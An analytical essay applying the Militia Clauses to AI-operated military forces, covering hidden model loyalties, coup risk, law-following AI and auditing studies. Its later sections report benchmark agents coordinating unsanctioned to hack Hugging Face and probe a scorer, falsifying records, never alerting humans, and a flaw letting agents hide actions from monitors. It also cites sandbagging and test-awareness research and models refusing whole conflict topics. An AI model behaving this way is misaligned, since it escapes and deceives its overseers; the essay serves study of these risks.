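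Katsas's reading is hard to limit because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and an agency could describe almost any such safeguard as manipulation. The majority also relied on the unresolved contract dispute, which may narrow the ruling a little. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company could promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation. They also called the process a sham because Hegseth announced the result four days before he made the formal finding, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

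The department has a stronger case on who should decide how the military uses a lawful weapon than on the designation. It is odd for a private company to make that decision for a whole country. But the department could have ended the contract and bought a different model without also forbidding its contractors to use Claude in their work for it.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its systems, though other federal agencies may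 still use it.

Governor Strong of Massachusetts was in a similar position in 1812, when he declined to supply the militia the President wanted. But Strong held a constitutional office and the President could not replace him, whereas Anthropic's customer could end its contract. Since June, Trump's memorandum has also required agencies, as far as the law allows, to cancel contracts with AI companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

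### Drones in the Guard

The Arizona Guard will be the first to field the Gray Eagle 25M, a large surveillance and attack drone that can take off and land automatically. Terrill (2026), in *Arizona Guard first to field Gray Eagle 25M drone*, reports that Arizona should receive eight by September 2027 and four more by the end of 2029. Congress has funded three Guard units equipped with the drone, and the Guard hopes to have a drone company in each of its eight infantry divisions.

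The federal government awarded the $389 million contract to develop the aircraft, and federal law requires Guard units to match Army units. So Arizona probably had little choice of software, and nothing public suggests that its governor could order changes to it. She would still decide whether and where the company flies in Arizona.

A state's choice of software can narrow even when its own soldiers run the equipment. In an exercise this autumn, the Florida Guard combined eight video feeds and data from about 82 devices, using a military mapping tool and a platform from the contractor Booz Allen. ExecutiveGov's *Florida National Guard Tests UAS, C2 at Drone Crucible 26.3* reports that the exercise helped connect Florida to a network that the National Guard Bureau and the federal command for North America already use. A state that picked incompatible software would cut itself off from that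 network.

Officers at the federal command's headquarters in Colorado watched the exercise remotely. Early Presidents had to rely on the states' own returns, but the federal government could now view live feeds from a governor's drones.

Washington State's Guard already has AI-assisted equipment. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom reports that the Guard received counter-drone sensors made by the defense company Anduril, whose Lattice software combines the sensors' data and automatically rates how dangerous an approaching drone is. It is unclear whether the state or the Pentagon chose Lattice, or who approves its updates.

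### Where one department holds both powers

The table compares the regular forces with a state's Guard that has not been called into federal service.

| Decision | Regular forces | A state's Guard at home |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes and federal money | Congress | Congress |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | The secretary of defense, within the statutes | Presumably the same rules, at least for federal equipment |
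| Choice of system | The department and its services | Mainly the Army and the Air Force |
| What a model will refuse to do | The developer, unless the department insists on other terms | The same, with no known role for the state |
| Changes after delivery | The developer or the department, with federal approval | The same, with no known role for the state |
| Orders to use it | The President and the secretary of defense, through their commanders | The governor |

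In the regular forces, the secretary issues the directive, his senior officials can waive the review it requires, and he is also in the chain of command. Congress can constrain him by statute, but it has left the details of human control to him. In the 1790s, Congress itself chose the militia's drill manual, and no President could waive it.

The robotics and autonomous systems command proposed in the Senate committee's draft could bring rule-setting and command even closer together. It would develop doctrine, run joint training, and be responsible for using the systems in operations through other commands.

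Rules and command will be more clearly separated in Arizona's drone company, where the Army will set the standards and the governor will give the orders. If the President calls the company into federal service, he will give the orders instead of the governor. His administration will already control what the developer may change in the software.

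## What the division would need to become for AI-operated forces

Arizona's drone company will have soldiers to run its aircraft, and the state's governor will give them their orders at home. In an AI-operated force, AI systems do most of the sensing, movement or shooting, so a unit might have one human commander and no soldiers under him. If the unit belonged to the Guard, clause 16 would presumably still let the state choose that commander. But the choice would matter much less if someone else had already decided how the machines respond to his orders.

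Nobody appears to have proposed the militia's divided command as a model for AI-operated forces. The closest published work addresses related problems. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require AI agents in government to refuse illegal orders. Applying the Militia Clauses to AI-operated forces is an analogy, and some of the powers carry over much better than others.

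| Power in the Militia Clauses | Nearest counterpart in an AI-operated force |
|---|---|
| Organizing | Deciding how many units there are, which model each one runs and how many human posts it has |
| Arming | Choosing the vehicles, weapons and sensors |
| Disciplining | Writing the behavior specification, which sets out what the model should do and refuse to do, and the tests it must pass |
| Training | Running the process that adjusts the model until it behaves as specified |
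| Appointing officers | Choosing who holds the command credentials, the digital keys without which a unit ignores an order |
| Governing | Giving orders and shutting units down |
| Calling forth | A legal trigger, such as a court's finding or a vote in Congress, that lets the national government use the units |

The behavior specification is the easiest part to match to the militia system because, like Steuben's drill manual, it is a written text that Congress could adopt for every state at once. Compliance is harder to check, since a captain could see at a muster whether his men had learned the drill, but a model's testers learn only how it behaves in the situations they thought to include.

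Command credentials resemble officers' commissions but are much easier to revoke. Removing a militia captain required a court-martial made up of other militia officers, whereas whoever runs the system that checks credentials could lock out every governor's commander in a moment. The Heritage Foundation's *Organizing the Militia* claims that the fitness tests of 1916 "effectively repealed" the states' power to appoint officers. That overstates the tests' effect in peacetime, but a body that certifies commanders could similarly end up choosing them. Congress could also shrink the states' power by using its own power to organize the militia. If it put all of a state's fleets under a single post, the governor would appoint one person, while earlier governors appointed the officers of whole regiments.

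Governing an AI-operated force would have no real counterpart to punishing a militiaman. Pennsylvania could fine a man for staying at home, but fining a fleet would serve no purpose. Courts can still punish the person who gave an illegal order, if prosecutors can identify that person. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an AI agent might have an erasable memory, and might even hide its lawbreaking from the person it serves so that he can deny knowing about it.

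A legal trigger might work better in software than it did on paper. The act of 1792 required a judge to notify the President before he used militia against lawbreakers. A fleet's software could reject the President's credentials for that purpose until a court had recorded such a notice. He couldn't get around the check by writing the governor's name at the top of an order, but anyone able to change the software could remove it.

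### The loyalties that training creates

Drill taught a militiaman to load his musket and keep his place in line, but it did not determine whom he would fight for. Captain Falkner, who drove into the riot at Oxford in 1962, had ties to his hometown and neighbors, and presumably opinions about desegregation, that did not come from his army training. An AI system's dispositions come largely from its training, so the people who run that training influence which orders the system accepts, what it treats as an emergency and whose instructions it follows when two commanders disagree.

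Hamilton and Randolph defended state appointment of militia officers by arguing that Congress could write the drill without winning the officers' loyalty. An AI-operated force differs mainly in that whoever trains the model may have its loyalty before any governor appoints a commander. The trainer would then have the loyalty that clause 16 withheld from Congress by leaving the appointment of officers to the states.

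This loss may be larger than it appears from the militia's record. Militia officers rarely used their loyalty to a state against a President, but in the clashes since 1957, the President had either a court order or at least a plausible legal argument. Nobody told Guard officers to stop an election or arrest members of Congress. A President who suspects that his officers would refuse such an order has a good reason not to give it, and the historical record would not show an order he never gave.

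O'Keefe and colleagues think this kind of restraint is very important. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse to help him. The article uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their principal, the person they serve, and will break the law whenever that helps him. A henchman may obey most laws, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. But it doesn't fear prison, and it won't betray its principal for a lighter sentence.

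Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a similar danger in two forms. A head of state could openly replace human personnel with AI systems that are loyal only to him, or the head of an AI project could secretly build in a loyalty to himself. Governors would have some warning of an open replacement, because they could read the specification and object to it, but they would have no such warning of a secret loyalty.

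O'Keefe and colleagues propose training the restraint into the agents. A law-following agent would serve its principal but refuse both illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out legal ones. Older proposals usually translated a few rules into computer code, which O'Keefe and colleagues argue is no longer necessary because current models can read statutes and court decisions for themselves. They compare a lawless agent to a person with a criminal record, whom the law already keeps out of many government jobs, and would similarly bar any agent that had not demonstrated rigorous obedience to the law.

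This would help most with flagrantly illegal orders. What a law-following fleet should have done in Los Angeles in June 2025 is less clear, because the appeals court reversed its view on whether the call was legal in October 2026. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, discuss having agents predict what a court would decide. Under that approach, the fleet would have deployed if it had correctly predicted the 2025 ruling, but not if it had predicted the 2026 ruling.

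Better legal reasoning would not remove this problem. According to the workshop report, OpenAI's o3 model was already earning A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, but the judges in the California case also had ample legal skill. The workshop's participants asked whether a law-following agent should interpret statutes by their wording or by their purpose, and how rigorously it should obey minor laws. Under the proposal, the trainer would answer those questions for a fleet and so have considerable power over when it acts.

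Existing law also covers some harms poorly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when a human takes them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a soldier may lawfully watch a public square, but an AI-operated fleet could watch every square in a city at once without breaking any rule in its specification.

Since Judge Katsas's ruling against Anthropic, a developer that chose on its own to train a military model to refuse illegal orders could get into trouble in the United States. Congress could require such refusals by statute, or keep AI agents out of such roles altogether. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on a ban, but they would prefer a narrower safeguard if one works, because AI agents could make government much more efficient.

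### Local commanders over one national model

The simplest design would copy little more than the militia's offices. The national government would train or buy one model for all the fleets, and each governor would appoint the human commanders of the fleets in his state. Arizona's arrangement will be fairly close to this. This design is cheap, the fleets can easily work together, and a President who wants to misuse them needs the cooperation of commanders he did not choose.

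The design gives no protection against a shared fault, which is a defect or hidden instruction in one model that affects every unit running it. If units in all fifty states ran the same model, a hidden instruction in it would override their commanders, however well the governors had chosen them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. *AI Integrity* (2026) adds that a sophisticated secret loyalty would not need a trigger, such as a code phrase, because the model would work toward the attacker's goals in all sorts of situations. Testers who looked only for triggers would therefore miss it.

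A supplier can also alter the force openly. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that a company's policies, updates or withdrawal of service can change what a military is able to decide in practice. The governors would not be the company's customers under this design, so they would have less influence over it than the Pentagon has.

The commanders may also rely on the model too much. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Major General William "Hank" Taylor, who consulted ChatGPT about leadership decisions affecting thousands of soldiers. The paper argues that people formally in control often defer to flawed AI advice, especially when they have little time or are unsure whether they may intervene. A state commander who receives a warning from the national model that an armed uprising has begun two counties away might have no other source to check.

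Governors could reduce the danger by keeping control of something the model cannot operate, such as the ammunition, the fuel or a mechanical switch on each vehicle. These controls would require more people and slow the fleets' response to a real attack, and they would not stop fleets that were already armed and fueled when the fault appeared.

### Separate models under one national standard

To follow clause 16 more closely, Congress would write the specification and the states, alone or in groups, would train their own models to meet it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly recommend that national governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. With separate models, a hidden instruction in one would affect only the fleets that run it.

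The states' models may be less independent than they look. Two states could hire different companies that start from the same base model or buy the same training data, so one act of tampering could affect both. The models would also share any flaw in the standard Congress sets. If that standard required every model to accept the President's word that an emergency exists, as *Martin v. Mott* required of soldiers, every state's model would comply with a false claim of invasion, even if separate teams had trained them.

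Cost would probably lead the states to use the same few models. States neglected militia drill even when it took only a few days a year, and training a capable model costs far more than a muster. Congress could pay for it, but the Guard's history suggests that Congress would attach conditions, and a state might eventually have to choose from a short federal list of approved models.

Another danger of this design is that a governor who controls the training could make the AI systems loyal to himself. This danger was smaller in the militia, because governors could appoint their friends as officers but could not make the soldiers agree with them.

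### A trainer, an inspector and commanders who answer to different bodies

Another possibility is to accept a small number of national models but separate the people who make them from the people who check them. A Defense Department agency or its contractor could train a model, an inspector who answers to Congress could examine it, and governors could appoint the commanders. Anyone trying to corrupt the whole force through its software would have to get the change past an inspector they did not employ. If they left the software alone, they would have to win over many commanders.

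The inspector would have more to check than the militia's brigade inspectors did. *AI Integrity* describes two ways to examine a model. Testers can put it in many situations and look for suspicious behavior, or they can search its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for signs of tampering. The inspector would also need the training records and would have to confirm that each fleet runs the version that passed. He should be able to block an update but not edit the model, because an inspector who could edit it could plant a fault of his own.

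The design depends on inspections that work. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say it is essential to verify that AI agents will obey the law before giving them government power. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) doubts that anyone can yet do this reliably, partly because some models have behaved well under testing and badly elsewhere. It warns that without such verification, the policy would reward systems for simulating obedience to the law. An inspector's certificate would have the same problem, and a bad one could be worse than none if it persuaded governors to stop locking up the ammunition.

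The political failures are easier to predict. The trainer, the inspector and most of the commanders could answer to members of the same party, even though the law assigns them to different bodies. Officials could also weaken the inspector without abolishing his post by cutting his office, as the Pentagon has proposed to do with its own testing office. And they might be allowed to waive his review in an emergency, when it would matter most, as they can under Directive 3000.09.

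Current American policy does the opposite, since Trump's memorandum leaves the approval of changes to the executive branch, which also commands the forces. The proposals in *AI Integrity* would not alter that. They include voluntary technical standards and new research programs on detecting tampering, which would help an inspector but would not give him the power to reject a change.

### An example with invented numbers

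A simple calculation shows why the number of models matters. Suppose a country has 50 fleets, and any 26 of them acting together could seize power. Each commander has a 0.2 chance of joining the plot, independently of the others. Each model has a 0.02 chance of a fault that gives the plotters every fleet running it, whatever the commanders decide. These numbers are invented, so the results are useful only for comparing the designs.

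If no model is faulty, the plotters need at least 26 willing commanders out of 50. On average they will find ten, and their chance of finding at least 26 is about one in two million. On these assumptions the commanders are a very strong safeguard, and nearly all of the danger comes from faulty models.

With one shared model, a fault gives the plotters all 50 fleets, so their chance of success is about 2 percent.

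With two models each running 25 fleets, the chance that exactly one model is faulty is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.92 percent. That fault gives the plotters 25 fleets, so they need only one willing commander among the other 25. The chance that all 25 refuse is 0.8 to the power of 25, or less than 0.4 percent. Adding the 0.04 percent chance that both models are faulty brings the plotters' total chance of success to about 3.9 percent.

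Two models are therefore worse than one, because twice as many models could go wrong and a fault in either would help the plotters almost as much as a fault in a single shared model.

With five models of ten fleets each, a fault in one model would leave the plotters needing 16 willing commanders out of the remaining 40, and the chance of that is only about 0.3 percent. Faults in two models at once would leave them needing six out of 30, which is slightly more likely than not, but the chance of exactly two faults is under 0.4 percent. The plotters' overall chance of success is about 0.25 percent.

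| Models | Fleets running each model | Chance that the plotters succeed | Chance that at least one model is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 25 | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 16 or 17 | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.25% | 9.6% |

The last column shows the drawback of having more models. With five models instead of one, the country is nearly five times as likely to have some faulty fleets, though far fewer of them at a time. Ten rogue fleets could still do terrible damage to a city, even if they could not take over the country.

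The result for two models depends heavily on how many fleets the plotters need. If they needed 31 instead of 26, a fault in one of the two models would leave them six short, and their overall chance would fall to about 1.5 percent, which is lower than with one model. A country that wanted to rely on separate models would have to guess how many fleets are enough to seize power and make sure that no single model ran anywhere near that many.

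The assumptions about independence matter even more. If there were also a 1 percent chance of a fault common to all five models, perhaps because their trainers bought the same data, the plotters' chance of success would rise from 0.25 percent to about 1.25 percent, and most of the benefit of having five models would disappear. If a popular President instead persuaded half the commanders, so that each joined with a probability of 0.5, the plotters would succeed about 44 percent of the time without any fault. The second case is plausible, since several governors from the President's own party willingly sent troops to Washington in 2025.

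One commenter on the Alignment Forum's page for *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that disloyal commanders and faulty models, which the example treats as separate risks, are connected. Plotters who rely on AI for a coup must hand it a great deal of power, and they have few people to help them keep it in check because most people would oppose the plot. A plot by a few commanders could therefore make it easier for a misaligned system, one with goals that nobody intended, to take power for itself.

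### Speed and unity of command

Joseph Story's arguments for unity of command and quick obedience seem even stronger for AI-operated forces, which may have only seconds to respond. A governor would not have time to consult lawyers about an incoming missile.

But most of the division concerns decisions that people can make well before an attack. They can train and inspect a model, appoint its commander and approve its updates months in advance. The fleets could also have standing permission to shoot down incoming missiles, much as the Pentagon's directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from its special review.

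The act of 1792 offers a sensible way to handle the rest, because it required a judge's notice for law enforcement at home but not for resisting an invasion. Plotters who want to seize power have to use their forces at home, where a delay of a few hours is usually more tolerable. They could claim that a domestic protest was part of an invasion, so the model would need a strict definition of invasion, for the same reason that the appeals court needed a strict definition of rebellion in 2026.

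Speed also makes human commanders a weaker restraint. A commander with ten seconds to approve a target that the model has chosen will probably approve it, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives good reasons to expect this. His appointment by a governor restrains the President only when he has enough time and information to refuse. This is another reason to put the restraint into slower decisions, such as whether a fleet may operate inside the country at all.

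Clause 16 largely preserves unity of command because it does not put two commanders in charge of a unit at the same time. An AI-operated force could copy this by transferring the credentials from the governor to the President when the legal trigger is met. But a transfer by software takes effect immediately, whereas in Los Angeles a day passed between the order and the deployment. A governor might learn of the transfer only when his fleets stopped responding.

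It would help if federal credentials expired automatically after a fixed period, as militia service once did, unless Congress renewed them. The President then couldn't keep a fleet just by dragging out a lawsuit. The inspector would have to control the clock so that the President couldn't change the expiry date.

Two authorities that both have some legal claim to the fleet could still give it conflicting orders. The workshop report notes that AI agents may have several principals whose interests conflict. The law on dual-status commanders also leaves open which orders to follow in a conflict, and so far the country has managed without an answer because these officers can use their judgment and telephone both sides. If nobody writes a rule for such conflicts into the fleet's specification, its training will produce one that nobody chose.

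### Deadlock

Division also makes it easier to do nothing, as Massachusetts and Connecticut showed in 1812. A country that needed the agreement of a trainer, an inspector and fifty governors before using its fleets might lose a war while they argued. A foreign enemy would have more people to bribe, threaten or confuse.

It helps to decide beforehand what happens if those who share command of a fleet disagree. If the dispute is over using the fleet against people at home, it should probably stay where it is until a court or Congress decides. If a foreign attack is plausible, the President's order should probably take effect at once and lapse if Congress does not confirm it. Governments already accept some deadlock to prevent illegal action. The workshop report lists injunctions and independent veto points among the tools that stop officials before they act, and argues that such tools matter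 more for AI agents because penalties afterward do little to deter them.

A dispute over software is harder to settle this way because both choices can be dangerous. Suppose the trainer finds a weakness that lets an enemy take over the fleets and sends out a repair, but the inspector suspects it contains a hidden instruction. Blocking the repair leaves the fleets exposed, and allowing it may hand them to the trainer. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty* notes that public guidance on buying AI increasingly calls for the right to roll back to an earlier version. If a commander could always return to the last version that passed inspection, the inspector could allow an urgent repair with less risk. But this does not help if the earlier version has the same weakness, or if the new one has already disabled the rollback.

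### A commander who turns a unit against the country

State officers turned their units against the nation in 1861. AI-operated forces would make this danger worse, because a governor who held the credentials for such a force would not have to persuade anybody to follow him. Kentucky's governor refused Lincoln's call for troops, but he could not stop tens of thousands of Kentuckians from fighting for the Union. Their own opinions limited him, just as they might have limited a tyrannical President.

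The simplest protection is to keep each fleet small. In the invented example, each commander controls at most one of the 50 fleets, so he can't take over the country alone, although he could terrorize his own state. A law-following model would also help if it recognized that an order to attack the national government was illegal. Recognizing this should be easier than judging the call to Los Angeles, but plotters rarely call their actions a rebellion. In 1861, Virginia's governor claimed that Lincoln was the one acting unlawfully.

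A court could be given the power to cancel a rogue commander's credentials, one commander at a time. If the President held that power, he could also cancel the credentials of every governor who opposed him, which would defeat the purpose of having separate commanders. In an emergency, a commander's credentials could be suspended briefly while the court heard the case. The suspension would have to end automatically, because a President could otherwise use a series of emergencies to remove opposing governors from command one after another.

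The national government could also keep its own AI-operated forces to deal with a rogue fleet. Leider (2020), in *Federalism and the Military Power*, notes that the Supreme Court has long treated Congress's power to raise armies as free of the limits in the Militia Clauses, so those clauses would not prevent this. But a President with enough fleets of his own could try to seize power without the governors' fleets, so the governors' choice of commanders could not stop him from trying. For divided command to restrain him, Congress would also have to limit the size of the AI-operated force he commands directly, much as Elbridge Gerry wanted to limit the army in 1787.

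## What tests and incidents show about many units running the same model

Divided command restrains a plot only if the units do not all go wrong together, and an inspector is useful only if he can find faults in a model that someone else trained. There seem to be no public tests of either assumption on military units, but researchers have tested both on ordinary AI models. A security test that went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026 is also directly relevant to the first assumption.

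### The attack on Hugging Face

That month OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking benchmark. Each agent was meant to work alone on its own task, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased model, and the rest were apparently copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

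When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. METR describes one that stayed out because it considered the activity malicious. Another agent's recorded reasoning ended with "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only three to six agents considered telling a human what was happening, and none did.

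OpenAI's agents had separate tasks and workspaces, but their choices were far from independent, which is a problem for a design that puts separate commanders over one model. About 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part until one confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose rapidly to more than 90 percent.

The agents also built a chain of command that no human had authorized. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with that agent. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own tasks. In an AI-operated force, such a chain among the machines could bypass the governors' commanders.

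The agents occasionally restrained each other. One asked the board whether it should email a stranger for access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first apparently complied.

The 90 percent figure covers only agents already on the message board, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched apparently never found it. The figure measures how these models behaved once in contact, not how many copies would seek contact. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally limit hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol, and one researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behavior, or whether the agents would have done anything worse.

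It also did not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", but this has not been proven.

No officer commanded these agents, none of them had weapons, and they were trying to pass a test, so we cannot infer from the incident how likely an armed fleet is to rebel. It suggests that separate commanders need separate communications, because the agents could not have cooperated without a shared channel. Using two models might not be enough, since copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined an attack carried out mostly by another model, although OpenAI had made both.

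### Mistakes that different models share

Giving each state its own model would help contain a hidden instruction, but different models can still make the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

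Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer made more similar mistakes. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when different companies had built them, so a government may find it hard to get models that are both good and independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between them. Two states could each choose one of those models and believe they had avoided a shared fault.

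The study then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms' choices had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared errors probably don't explain the whole gap.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors moved together perfectly. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters but takes that range from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

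For AI-operated forces, these results matter most for unintentional errors. Five models from five companies might all mistake a protest for an armed uprising, or all accept a forged report of an invasion as real. The studies used exam questions, résumés and forecasts, so they don't show how often this would happen with camera images or radar. They are even less informative about sabotage, because a plotter who corrupts one company's model may not have corrupted its competitors' models. The 1 percent chance of a common fault in the invented example is still a guess.

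### Finding a behavior that someone has hidden

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them not to admit to it. One behavior was a secret geopolitical loyalty, which is close to what a plotter would want in a fleet. An AI auditor then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

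With only a chat window, the auditor succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best additional tool, which tried a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that looked inside the model sometimes did better than the chat window but worse overall than the best prompting tools. How the researchers had trained the models also made a large difference. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of audits of the easier models but lost most of its advantage on the hardest ones. An inspector's chances may therefore depend heavily on choices made by the trainer he is supposed to check.

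A military inspector would in one respect have a harder job than the auditor in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, which started with the information that every model was hiding something and had no innocent models to accuse. But that auditor was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working within a tight limit, and human experts with better tools and several months might do much better.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include innocent models. One team prepared five models. Two secretly underperformed on certain tests, and the other three were harmless but could have odd habits that might mislead an investigator. After 160 hours of work, a second team had judged only one model correctly. It missed one of the guilty models and accused all three innocent ones. Given another 80 hours and permission to train the models itself, the team caught the guilty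 model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

The idea came from an earlier auditing game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, which had not used decoys of this kind. The decoys matter because, in a design with a separate inspector, his false alarms could block a repair that the fleets urgently need. Officials who had watched him reject three good models would also have an excuse to ignore him when he rejected a bad one.

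More encouragingly, training on a single correct example restored full performance in every model that was holding back, so the fault was easier to remove than to detect. But these models were concealing an ability, and the researchers knew what a correct answer looked like. It is much less clear what example would remove a loyalty that nobody has found. Taylor and colleagues' game involved one team of investigators and few models, so its scores are not reliable success rates. Still, a team that sets out to fool the investigators is a fair stand-in for a corrupt trainer.

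The Hugging Face investigation ran into two other problems that an inspector of AI-operated forces would probably share if they relied on a fleet's own logs and used a copy of its model to read them. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied. Agents had also falsified records in at least 96 transcripts, although the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests.

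Slow investigations are also a problem. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

### When a model recognizes the test

An inspector also needs the model to behave in tests as it would in service. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which simple detectors read the internal activity of six models. Given one prompt from a test and one from real use, the best detector for each model identified the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The internal activity of all six models therefore differs between test prompts and real ones, though this does not prove that the difference affects their behavior.

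Studies disagree about how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers adjusted a model's awareness of being tested and changed how safely it behaved, though the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that behavior changed little when models said they were being tested.

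The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognize the test. An honest inspector should do the same, but a government would then have a fleet that nobody could certify.

A fleet's sensors could give it many clues that it was in an exercise, such as its position on a known test range. Testers could feed it recordings from real operations instead, but they would have none of the case that matters most here, an American President using AI-operated forces to seize power.

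### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. These evaluators are probably the closest thing yet to a separate inspector, since they examine models they did not train.

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had already tried a small version at OpenAI that summer, with one researcher each. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The pilot is good evidence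 that outsiders can find weaknesses in a monitoring system, though that is easier than finding a hidden loyalty in a model.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had access to its systems, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on November 16. The most relevant here is the one with Apollo Research, which will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) sets out many of that agreement's limits.

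| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it holds back for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
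| Publication | No prior approval; METR can publicly question redactions | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

Apollo's researchers may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorized, but OpenAI agreed not to hide information merely because it is unfavorable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements are welcome but do not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He seems right, at least about Apollo's terms, which are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Anthropic's terms also differ between evaluators. SecureBio, which is reviewing its work on biological and chemical weapons risks, needs permission to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

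The rights the companies have announced cover access and publication, but do not appear to include the power to stop a release or an update. The companies also choose their own evaluators, much as each state appointed the inspectors of its own militia in 1792. An inspector of military models who had only these rights would be even weaker, because he could publish very little about a classified system.

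### Orders that break the law

A few researchers have begun to test whether models refuse illegal orders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and treated refusal as a sign that the model would follow the law. At the time, the experiment was one of the few published tests of language models against the law of armed conflict.

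*WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and found that their tendency to refuse did not match how well they followed the law when they did engage. The closed commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, apparently because of the subject rather than because the orders were illegal. All the models had significant gaps in legal compliance. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27 percent and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 percent.

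The choice of model also matters. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), 21 models answered 519 questions based on American rules for the law of war, the use of force and military ethics. How well they followed the rules varied substantially, and the failures were systematic.

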